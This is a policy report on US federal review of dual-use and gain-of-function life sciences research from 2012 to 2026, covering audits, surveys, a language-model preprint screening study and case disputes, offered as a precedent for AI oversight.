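# US review of dual-use research of concern as a precedent for AI oversight

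## What the policies cover and how a project is reviewed

Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but someone could also use its results to do harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine can help improve the vaccine or help someone defeat it. Since 2012 the US government has required extra review of dual-use research of concern (DURC), a small subset of this work in the life sciences, when it is federally funded. Policies from 2012 and 2014 set up the system, and a 2024 policy merged them with separate guidance on pandemic pathogens. A stricter policy replaced all of these in July 2026. All four policies attach conditions to federal research money rather than license experiments, and this limits whom they can reach. Several proposals would put AI research and AI models through a similar review.

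### What counts as DURC

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines DURC as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The harm may be to public health, agriculture, animals, the environment, military or other materials, or national security.

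The words about modification keep the category small by excluding the large part of microbiology that could help an attacker only after years of further work. The 2014 version similarly required that the results be open to direct misuse. The 2024 text defines "reasonably" to mean that people with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a more than trivial likelihood, though they need not be confident of it. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The definitions give no numerical thresholds, so two careful committees could draw the line in different places.

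Older federal rules on pathogens mostly dealt with accidents, such as the infection of a laboratory worker. A government notice in the Federal Register (2014) distinguished these from the deliberate misuse of legitimate results. Such misuse became the subject of a public dispute in 2011 over two H5N1 avian influenza projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on March 29, 2012.

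The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded or conducted, identify any DURC, weigh its risks and benefits, and make sure someone managed the risks. The 2014 policy gave a matching duty to the universities and companies that receive the money, on the reasoning that they know best what happens in their own laboratories. It came out that September and took effect a year later.

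### The filter of 2014

A project came under the 2014 policy if it met three conditions. It had to directly involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins in a form that was not attenuated (weakened). It had to produce, aim to produce or be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent easier to transmit. Finally, an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that the institution set up or borrowed, had to judge that the work met the definition of DURC.

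Checking a list of 15 agents is easier than predicting an experiment's effects, and people disagreed about who should make the prediction. The draft policy left it to the committee. In nine of the 14 public comments on this point, commenters wanted the investigator to assess the effects too. In four, they objected that the assessment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise. Under the final policy, both the investigator and the committee make the assessment, according to the Federal Register notice.

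The government kept the narrow scope it had proposed because this kind of review was new to many institutions. Eleven of 18 comments favored that scope or a smaller one. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects, and the government did roughly that twelve years later.

Once an IRE had completed its review, the institution had 30 days to tell the funding agency about any project within the policy's scope, including projects that were not DURC. For DURC, the institution had 90 days from the finding to submit a draft risk mitigation plan, which set the conditions for doing and communicating the research. The agency had 60 days to approve a final version.

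In 2017, the White House issued separate guidance for research that might make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The guidance, which became known as the P3CO framework (for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), recommended that departments review such proposals before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted its own version that December, which released HHS from a 2014 pause on this kind of research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in March 2025 that no other agency had built a review process under the guidance.

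### Review step by step under the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy combined the two tracks and widened both. Category 1 replaces the old DURC rules. It has a much longer list of agents and covers nine experimental outcomes instead of seven. The list includes every agent and toxin that federal law regulates as a "select agent", all pathogens in the highest risk group, and most in the second highest.

Category 2, which has no list of agents, covers research expected to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A PEPP is a pathogen that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, so that it may threaten public health or national security. The category also covers work with extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogens such as smallpox. A virus collected from nature is not a PEPP, however dangerous it is. Routine surveillance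 and vaccine production usually fall outside the category. A project that fits both categories counts as Category 2.

The investigator first compares the planned work with the agents and outcomes in the policy and tells the funding agency, in the proposal, if the work may fall within the policy's scope. The review continues only once the agency has judged the proposal's scientific merit and is considering funding it. This order spares committees from reviewing proposals that will never be funded, a burden that institutions had complained about in the draft of the 2014 policy.

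The agency then notifies the institution, and the IRE reviews the project. The IRE must have at least five members, who between them have expertise in biosafety, and anyone involved in the project must step aside. An existing biosafety committee or a commercial one can serve as the IRE. The IRE checks the investigator's assessment, decides on the category and reports the result to the agency within 30 days, and the agency verifies it. For research in either category, the IRE and the investigator together write a risk-benefit assessment and a draft risk mitigation plan, which the agency must receive within 90 days of the finding. An investigator who disagrees with the IRE can appeal within the institution.

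For Category 1, the funding agency makes the decision. Its reviewers ask whether the potential benefits justify the potential risks, and the experiments under review cannot start until the agency approves the plan. The rest of the project can go ahead in the meantime.

A Category 2 project goes one level higher, to a review group convened by the department. The group's members do not report directly to the head of the unit that would fund the work, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies can contribute information. The group weighs risks against benefits and must also find that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question, that the laboratory can respond to an accident or a security breach, and that the work is ethically justifiable. It then makes a recommendation, and an official of at least assistant secretary rank, or a designee ranked only slightly lower,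 makes the final decision.

Agencies should finish their part within 90 days of receiving the documents "to the extent practicable". Since the institution has its own 90 days, an answer could take half a year from the IRE's finding.

Oversight continues after approval. Investigators report once a year on Category 1 work and twice a year on Category 2, and the IRE reviews each risk mitigation plan at least annually. If an experiment unexpectedly moves into either category, the investigator must halt it, notify the agency and the institution, and complete the assessment before continuing. In an emergency, a department can waive the whole process for a named agent for 180 days at a time.

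An agency can penalize violations by suspending, limiting or ending the project's funding, and the institution can also lose future funding for other life sciences research. This is a serious threat to a university with a large federal portfolio, but it does less to get projects identified for review. The IRE normally acts when an investigator flags something, and the investigator has the most to lose from a delay. The 2024 policy lets agencies ask about proposals that nobody flagged, but does not require them to look for any.

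### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight.

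The order also called for a suspension of federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready. NIH gave its grantees until June 30, 2025 to search their portfolios for projects that met the order's definition (NIH, 2025). According to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, NIH suspended funding for this work that June.

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, but the replacement did not come out until July 20, 2026. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied to research the 2024 policy would have covered. For over a year, the most dangerous projects were on hold and the rest had no clear rules.

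### What the 2026 policy changed

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the lists of agents and the two categories. Its central term is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which can involve any biological agent or biological toxin. Research is DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

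- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

No federal agency may fund DGOF research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Under the 2024 policy, such a project could go ahead if officials found that its benefits justified the risks. The new policy has no such step for DGOF, although its definition of the term may still leave room for some weighing of benefits and risks. According to a footnote, certain research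 will help to develop medical countermeasures, and reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. The footnote's effect will depend on how reviewers apply it.

Research that might turn out to be DGOF ("potential DGOF" in the policy) goes to a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for the whole government. Despite its name, federal funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases, and the funding agency then decides. The risk mitigation plan used to set the conditions for doing dangerous work, but it must now contain changes to the experiments that prevent the dangerous outcome.

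A project classed as potential DGOF gets a review, while one classed as DGOF gets no federal money. Under the policy's definitions, research has "potential" when experts would expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood, and it is DGOF when the risk is "substantial". The policy gives no figure for either threshold.

Enforcement relies on signed statements. Every investigator who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and the institution must attest that the answer is correct. The ITPRB may audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but it is not required to audit any. An investigator whose work may have become DGOF must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If such a result is not recognized and reported, both the investigator and the institution can lose their current funding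 and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. For purposes of the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money it paid out on false statements, new awards must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay.

The policy separately bars federal funding for life sciences research involving countries or institutions "of concern" and requires a risk assessment for work in other countries with weak oversight.

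### Which parts are in force

The 2026 policy formally replaced its predecessors immediately, but much of what it requires was to be put in place in stages. Agencies had 90 days (until about October 18, 2026) to set up the ITPRB and 120 days (until about November 17) to issue guidance to institutions. Another passage gives departments 180 days for their own implementation guidance. Institutions have until about January 16, 2027 to appoint their committees and contact officers.

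In the meantime, the 2025 suspension continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, keeps every project flagged as potential DGOF on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The suspension lifts only when both the guidance and the review body exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal rule changes with entries up to November 16, shows that researchers were still waiting for the guidance one day before it was due. Neither the list nor NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page mentions the review body, the ITPRB, so it is uncertain whether it was in place by its October deadline. Until it is working, projects that the policy would only send to review cannot be approved.

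| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 15 listed agents and toxins, seven effects, then a judgement on DURC | Category 1: longer list of agents, nine outcomes, then a judgement on DURC. Category 2: research expected to create, use or transfer a PEPP or an extinct pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent, seven outcomes, possible serious harm to society |
| Who decides | IRE identifies DURC; funding agency approves the plan | IRE proposes the category; funding agency decides on Category 1; department reviews Category 2 and a senior official decides | DGOF: no federal funding. Potential DGOF: ITPRB recommends, funding agency decides |
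| Sanction | Suspension, limitation or loss of federal funding | The same, with possible loss for other life sciences research at the institution | Loss of current funding, up to five years' ineligibility, other penalties under federal law |
| Privately funded research | Covered at institutions with federal life sciences money; encouraged elsewhere | Institutions with federal money attest to equivalent oversight, where agencies have authority to ask; encouraged elsewhere | Institutions with federal life sciences money look for it and report it yearly; encouraged elsewhere, with a possible effect on later eligibility |

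### One project under three policies

Suppose a university laboratory applies to NIH for money to study an influenza strain on the 2014 list and expects the work to make the strain more transmissible.

Under the 2014 policy, the investigator reports both facts to the IRE, which will very probably judge the project to be DURC. The university notifies NIH within 30 days and sends a draft plan within 90. NIH approves a plan within another 60 days, perhaps with limits on who may handle the virus and how the team will publish, and the experiment begins. From the end of 2017, the HHS framework could add a department-level review before HHS funded the project, if the experiment might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

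Under the 2024 policy, the project may stay in Category 1, where NIH decides, if the strain is likely to spread better only among birds. If the strain is likely to spread better among people and could then cause a pandemic, the project is in Category 2 and goes up to HHS. Approval is harder to get there but still possible, and the university would have to show that no safer experiment could answer the question.

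Under the 2026 policy, the investigator must attest that the project seeks an outcome on the list. If the modified virus could also seriously harm society (one of the policy's examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system), the project is DGOF and the application cannot proceed. The laboratory can redesign the study so that greater transmissibility is no longer the aim or a substantial risk. The redesigned study is then a potential DGOF project, which the ITPRB can consider once it is operating.

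If a company that takes no federal money ran the original project, the three policies would not require a committee, a plan or anyone's approval, and the company could go ahead with an experiment that no federal agency may now fund. The 2014 and 2024 policies "strongly encouraged" such companies to set up their own review. The 2026 policy repeats the encouragement and adds that ignoring it may count against a company that later applies for federal funding or contracts. The company would still have to obey the select agent regulations, which govern the possession, use and transfer of the listed strain whoever pays for the research. The first footnote of the 2026 policy states that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take a new statute, and that an interagency working group is to explore the options.

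## What records, audits and surveys show

Review could succeed at preventing misuse and accidents, at identifying risky projects, and at limiting delays to harmless work. Prevention matters most, but nobody can observe it directly. If a risk mitigation plan keeps a method out of an attacker's hands, the attack does not happen, and the public record looks the same as if nobody had planned an attack.

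The events are also rare. For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), auditors searched the literature on "gain-of-function research of concern", their term for work on microbes that could increase the risk of human illness or death. They found no source that identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitively resulted from it. Seven of the eight experts they interviewed identified none either, and the eighth said that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the yearly risk is small, the record would be clean with good review or with none. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, made a similar point about deliberate attacks, which have been too few to give a baseline for estimating the danger.

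The evidence that does exist is about how many projects reviewers find, whether they miss any, and how much trouble the process causes.

### How many projects agencies singled out

Public counts of DURC designations are scarce. Rappert cites one that NIH compiled in early 2012, around the time the first policy came out. NIH had 381 outside projects and 404 of its own that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins. Ten of these 785 projects (about 1.3%) counted as DURC, all of them outside projects.

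Later figures cover only the first step of screening, which identifies research with the listed agents. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 such proposals and projects a year between December 2017 and June 2024. They did not publish how many were DURC. Agencies send that information to the president's homeland security adviser, along with the risks they found and the safeguards they chose.

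By June 2017, no agency had reported a risk mitigation plan in which researchers agreed to leave details out of a publication, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Redaction, the most direct way to keep a dangerous method from readers, apparently went unused in the policy's first five years.

In about seven years, HHS conducted department-level reviews of four projects under the P3CO framework, all of them from NIH. Two were avian influenza projects that had begun in 2013 and stopped during the 2014 funding pause. HHS approved both in 2018, with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The third, submitted in 2019, also involved influenza. The reviewers found it acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after a revision replaced the work on enhanced pathogens with other methods, according to GAO's *Public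 Health Preparedness* (2023). The fourth, in 2024, consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens and did not get approval.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that such a low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. Epstein himself was a White House biosecurity official in 2017. As a rough comparison, NIH had identified 21 projects or awards containing experiments that fell under the 2014 pause.

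### Four explanations for a low count

Dangerous experiments may be rare. Most research on a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous, and the officials who defined DURC meant the category to be small.

The filter may also be too narrow. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 covered only 15 agents and toxins. The P3CO framework had no list, but it applied only if the resulting pathogen was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The 2014 pause had a looser test, covering any experiment that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The difference between the pause's test and the P3CO test may account for much of the drop from 21 projects to four.

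Rappert gives several reasons why reviewers may be missing cases that fit the definition. The process starts with the investigator, and many studies have found that few scientists are aware of how others could misuse their work. Reviewers look at one experiment at a time, but science is cumulative, so any single result can seem to add little to what earlier papers revealed. Reviewers also tend to take the benefits of research for granted but ask for evidence of the risks, even though they lack good information about possible attackers and an agreed method for weighing risks against benefits.

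Some projects may change before anyone counts them. A committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, decides which outside proposals need department-level review. According to GAO, applicants can then proceed with the review, modify or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. A project that drops its risky part never enters the department's total, even though the policy has had its intended effect. Scientists may also change their work without being asked. In a 2007 survey of life scientists that Rappert describes, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, so the true share could be very different.

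A total alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Rappert complained in 2014 that nobody was collecting systematic data on how often reviews identified research of concern and what reviewers then decided, which made it hard to learn from experience. The 2012 policy did set up regular reporting, but the reports were for the White House.

### What the auditors and the advisory board found

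A central concern of GAO's 2023 audit of the P3CO framework was that proposals needing review might not reach HHS. HHS could review only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and agencies had to send those "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a phrase the framework did not define. One expert told the auditors that it could mean "more likely than not" to some readers and "certain" to others, and HHS officials agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance instructing staff to refer a proposal when in doubt.

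The auditors concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal. This weakness in the rules makes missed cases plausible but does not establish that there were any.

GAO also criticized the secrecy of the reviews. HHS did not publish its reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research and that proposals contain confidential ideas. GAO accepted that some details were sensitive, but the secrecy prevented its auditors from judging whether the reviewers had the right expertise.

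The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, judged the review group more favorably. It found that the group "appears to have the appropriate expertise", although it too wanted more transparency. HHS had requested the board's evaluation, whereas the GAO works for Congress. Because the group's membership stayed secret, outsiders could not check which assessment was more accurate.

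The board agreed with the framework's focus on human disease but noted that nothing similar existed for enhanced animal or plant pathogens. It also wanted US-funded research abroad to go through equivalent oversight. According to Epstein's summary, the board recommended that review cover moderately as well as highly transmissible and virulent pathogens, because COVID-19 had shown that a virus of modest virulence could do enormous damage. It also proposed ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and merging the DURC and P3CO rules. The 2024 policy adopted much of this advice.

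For its 2026 report, GAO examined how HHS agencies review pathogen research in general and found their procedures consistent with federal biosafety guidance. The auditors relied on policies, forms and interviews, so the finding is good evidence that the agencies have a process but weaker evidence that they make the right decisions. The report recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. Officials at two HHS agencies favored releasing such general information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and said it would ensure transparency once the new federal policy was in place.

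HHS had responded similarly to the 2023 audit. As of December 2025, it had not carried out the recommendations to define its referral standard or to publish more about the review process, although the 2024 government-wide policy had defined "reasonably anticipated".

### What biosafety staff think

Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed people who run the review process at universities and companies. The survey took place in March and April 2024, when the 2014 DURC policy and the P3CO framework still applied. They invited 1,096 people from a professional association and from NIH's list of contacts at biosafety committees. Of these, 541 answered at least part of the survey, and the analysis used the 520 who worked in the United States.

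Respondents rated how well each policy reduced risk, from 1 ("not effective at all") to 5 ("extremely effective"). The DURC policy averaged 2.80 and the pandemic-pathogen policy 2.65, both a little below "moderately effective". The averages did not differ significantly between universities, companies and government laboratories.

Funding received lower ratings. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), academic respondents rated financial support for DURC oversight 2.13 and for pandemic-pathogen oversight 1.83. They rated financial support for the select agent rules, which are binding law, 2.87. An institution with a limited budget has an obvious reason to fund the select agent program first, because that program's inspectors can visit.

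Respondents did not find the policies especially hard to run. On a scale where 5 is "extremely difficult", academic staff rated the DURC policy 2.96 and the pandemic pathogens policy 3.23. They also rated each policy's effect on research as almost exactly neutral. This is some evidence that review did not delay much harmless work, but it comes from the staff who administer the rules. Investigators waiting for approval might have answered differently.

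Of the 300 respondents who answered, 134 (45%) said that their workplace reviewed experiments outside the DURC policy's scope. The share was 52% at private non-profits, 46% at public institutions and 27% at for-profit companies. It was 56% where the biosafety team had at least five people and 20% where one person worked alone. Voluntary review takes staff time, so these answers suggest that many professionals found the official list too short.

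All of this measures opinion, and much of the data is missing. More than half of the respondents did not give their age, education or years of experience. The test statistics imply that only about 250 of the 520 rated the DURC policy's effectiveness and about 200 rated the other policy's. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution. Gillum and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect general optimism, since people who thought highly of their own workplace's system for reporting violations tended to think better of the federal policies too.

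### Screening what researchers publish

Another approach is to look for worrying content in papers rather than study the review process. Journals have done this since 2003, when a group of editors agreed to check submissions for security risks, but they found very little. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent three of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason.

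In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried a more systematic search with a language model. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share work before peer review. Filtering these for the names of agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms left 2,361 papers (4.5%). They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria corresponded to DURC, three to enhanced pandemic pathogens, and five to other sensitive details such as production methods. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

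The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%), including 114 under the DURC criteria and 142 under the pandemic-pathogen criteria, with some overlap. All 1,000 had already passed the keyword filter. If these newest papers are typical of the others that passed, the model would flag about 1% of all the preprints, and about 0.5% under the DURC criteria.

| Screening | Papers or projects screened | Singled out | Share |
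|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 for extra biosecurity review | 0.02% |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 with dual-use potential | 0.04% |
| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects with high-consequence agents | 10 designated DURC | 1.3% |
| bioRxiv, 2024–2025 | 1,000 preprints that passed a keyword filter | 114 flagged on DURC criteria | 11.4% |

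Even after an adjustment for the keyword filter, the model flagged papers at more than ten times the Nature editors' rate. Some of this gap must come from a difference in thresholds, since the editors were deciding whether to publish, while the model was scoring how much relevant technical detail an abstract contained.

The error checks give only limited reassurance. The researchers also scored 500 bioRxiv papers that had not passed the keyword filter and 500 papers from a server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Both sets averaged close to zero, against 1.16 for the filtered papers. The model can therefore distinguish pathogen research from other subjects, but these results don't show whether it can distinguish dangerous pathogen research from ordinary pathogen research, which is the difficult part of a DURC review. There was no large-scale check by human experts.

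The results depended heavily on the choice of model. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's figure. GPT-4.1 was also not very consistent across its three runs. On a standard measure of agreement, eight of the 17 criteria reached the level considered acceptable for exploratory work, and none reached the level considered reliable. The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently. For example, one is "altered host range" in the main results and "enhanced transmissibility" in the reliability results.

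Even an accurate flag would not prove that someone had skipped a review. A committee may have examined the project and allowed publication, as DURC review normally does. The authors may work in another country or without US federal money. The criteria came from the 2024 policy, but the rules in force for much of the period were older and narrower. Sharma and colleagues present the flags as a map of openly available information, which is all the method can support.

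### Why the survey and the official counts disagree

The evidence conflicts most sharply over enhanced pandemic pathogens. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, more than 60 respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said their workplace conducted research that might generate them. Only three institutions had ever sent such work to HHS for review. Epstein argues that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of this research, and finds neither possibility reassuring.

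Misunderstanding could explain much of the difference. The survey question covered research that "may generate" such pathogens, a looser test than "reasonably anticipated", and gave no time period. Some respondents may have counted vaccine or surveillance work that the framework exempted. If nine in ten of the institutions misread the definition, about five would remain, which is not far from three.

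Private funding is a weaker explanation. Gillum and colleagues write that 23 of these respondents worked for private companies, which can fall outside the federal rules. But their percentages imply that about 15 of the 23 worked at non-profits. That category would include private universities, many of which depend on federal grants.

The evidence that the filter is narrow is stronger than the evidence that many cases were missed. The advisory board wanted a broader definition, and 45% of those who answered the survey's question on the subject said their institutions already looked beyond the official list. The evidence for missed cases consists of an undefined standard, a puzzling survey answer and a set of machine-generated flags, none of which identifies a project that HHS should have reviewed but did not. To find out whether many cases were missed, independent experts would have to re-examine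 a random sample of the projects that nobody flagged. The optional audits in the 2026 policy could supply such a sample.

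## What individual cases show

Individual disputes are a much better guide than counts of reviewed projects to how a risky project gets past reviewers, because the people involved often had to explain in public what they had approved and why.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In late 2011, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to look at two draft papers on H5N1 avian influenza that had already been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. According to Epstein, the papers described versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in influenza studies.

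The board could only give advice. It first recommended that the journals publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the research. In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to recommend it for the other. Both came out that year.

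Whichever decision was right, the board got involved very late. The modified viruses already existed, and so did any risk of an accident with them. The board could still influence only how much readers would learn, and people at two journals had already seen the drafts.

The 2012 policy, issued within weeks of the vote, moved the first check to the funding stage. Epstein notes that its lists of agents and effects would have caught both projects. But the policy held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller possible consequences. In February 2013, HHS added a stricter framework for this kind of H5N1 work. HHS itself had to approve a project, and one condition was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Otherwise, the research would create a danger that might never have existed, in return for little benefit. Epstein criticizes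 the 2024 policy for leaving out any such condition.

### The Boston University coronavirus study

On October 14, 2022, a group at Boston University led by the virologist Mohsan Saeed posted a preprint about a hybrid of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. Two days later, the *Daily Mail* ran a headline about a deadly new strain with an 80% "kill rate". The next day, an NIH official said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*.

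The 80% figure was for mice that are very sensitive to the virus. The original strain had killed all such mice in earlier research, while Gillum and Vogel (2022) write that Omicron, the other parent of the hybrid, killed none. The hybrid was therefore less lethal than the original strain but more lethal than Omicron, so whether the team had "enhanced" a virus depends on which parent is the baseline.

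The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said the university did not need to clear the work with NIH because it had paid for the work itself, according to Branswell (2022), in *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*. The laboratory's biosafety committee and Boston's Public Health Commission had both approved the work.

However, the preprint acknowledged five NIH grants. Lauer (2022), an NIH deputy director, wrote to the university to ask why. Waters (2022), its associate provost for research, replied that the authors should not have cited three of the five. The other two had paid for shared instruments that the team used. One of the three had paid for a platform for generating variants of the virus, and Saeed then used that platform in the disputed study. Federal money had thus helped pay for the tools but, by the university's account, not for the experiment.

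Neither federal review process was designed to cover this experiment. The virus was not among the 15 agents listed in the DURC policies, and nobody had proposed the experiment to NIH, so the agency had nothing to refer for review under the P3CO framework. Zimmer and Mueller add that officials did not generally apply the framework to experiments that researchers thought of after winning a grant.

Experts also disagreed about the danger. Syra Madad, a member of the advisory board, thought the study met the criteria for department-level review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider it especially risky, because the virus circulating among people had evolved far beyond both variants. These opinions are compatible, since a review could have ended in approval.

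NIH's rebuke seemed inconsistent with how the government treated similar work. A month earlier, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a study in which they infected mice with comparable hybrids. The FDA said the framework did not apply because its scientists wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that what matters is the result researchers could anticipate, whatever they intend. NIH also did not explain why it had reviewed proposals from a Texas group that altered coronaviruses in this way, mostly for tests on cells, without referring them to the department.

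Boston University promised to have the acknowledgments corrected and to give its researchers better guidance on citing grants. These promises did not settle when a university should tell a funder about work the funder is not paying for. The 2026 policy partly settles that question through its reporting duty for privately funded work.

### The mpox experiment at NIH

In the same month, October 2022, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned HHS and NIH about work in NIH's own laboratories. Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, had told *Science* earlier that year that he planned to put genes from a more lethal type of mpox virus into a less deadly one. Officials and Moss answered that the experiment was hypothetical and had never taken place, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*.

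HHS and NIH also told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nobody had formally proposed the experiment. Minutes cited in the House committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* show that NIH's own biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015. Axios (2024) reported that HHS conceded this after repeated denials.

The approval does not prove that anyone did the experiment. The committee's Republican staff wrote that they needed more evidence to be confident it had not happened, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. Most of the public account comes from one party in a bitter political dispute over NIH. Still, the minutes and HHS's concession establish that Congress received a false account of the approval for more than a year.

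In 2015 no dual-use rule required a higher level of review for the mpox proposal, because neither the list of 15 agents nor the 2014 funding pause covered mpox. The proposal was approved by a biosafety committee, whose main job is to check that a laboratory can contain its work safely. The committee's agency also employed the scientist, paid for the research and later answered the questions from Congress. The 2024 policy would probably have applied to the proposal, because the more lethal type of mpox virus is a select agent.

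NIH also decided for itself whether the stricter rules applied to bat coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to Epstein, NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the P3CO framework covered the project. But it told the researchers to stop and report back if any hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one. NIH has said the project's viruses were genetically too different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it.

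In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) counts these experiments among those that the HHS panel should have vetted. Epstein finds that NIH was within its rights because the criteria called for so much subjective judgment. The stopping condition suggests that NIH took the possibility of a more dangerous virus seriously. Even so, NIH both wanted to fund the work and decided that nobody above it needed to review it.

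### The horsepox synthesis

In 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper on their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Critics feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company that hoped to develop a vaccine, had paid for the work. The US policies did not apply to a privately funded project in another country, and horsepox was not on their list of 15 agents.

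The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Zimmer and Mueller in 2022 that recommendations without the force of law "will not add up to anything". The select agent program, which is legally binding, is one possible model.

GAO has called for a single federal body to assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including those of privately funded research. The government had not acted by December 2025. A US law might have stopped Tonix from paying for the horsepox work, but it would not have governed the laboratory in Alberta that did it.

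### The suspensions of 2025

In July 2025 the main complaint was that the government had stopped too much research. NIH had suspended about 40 projects under Executive Order 14292. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. A year later *Science* covered the new policy in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of that article, all 40 projects were still on hold and about half involved tuberculosis.

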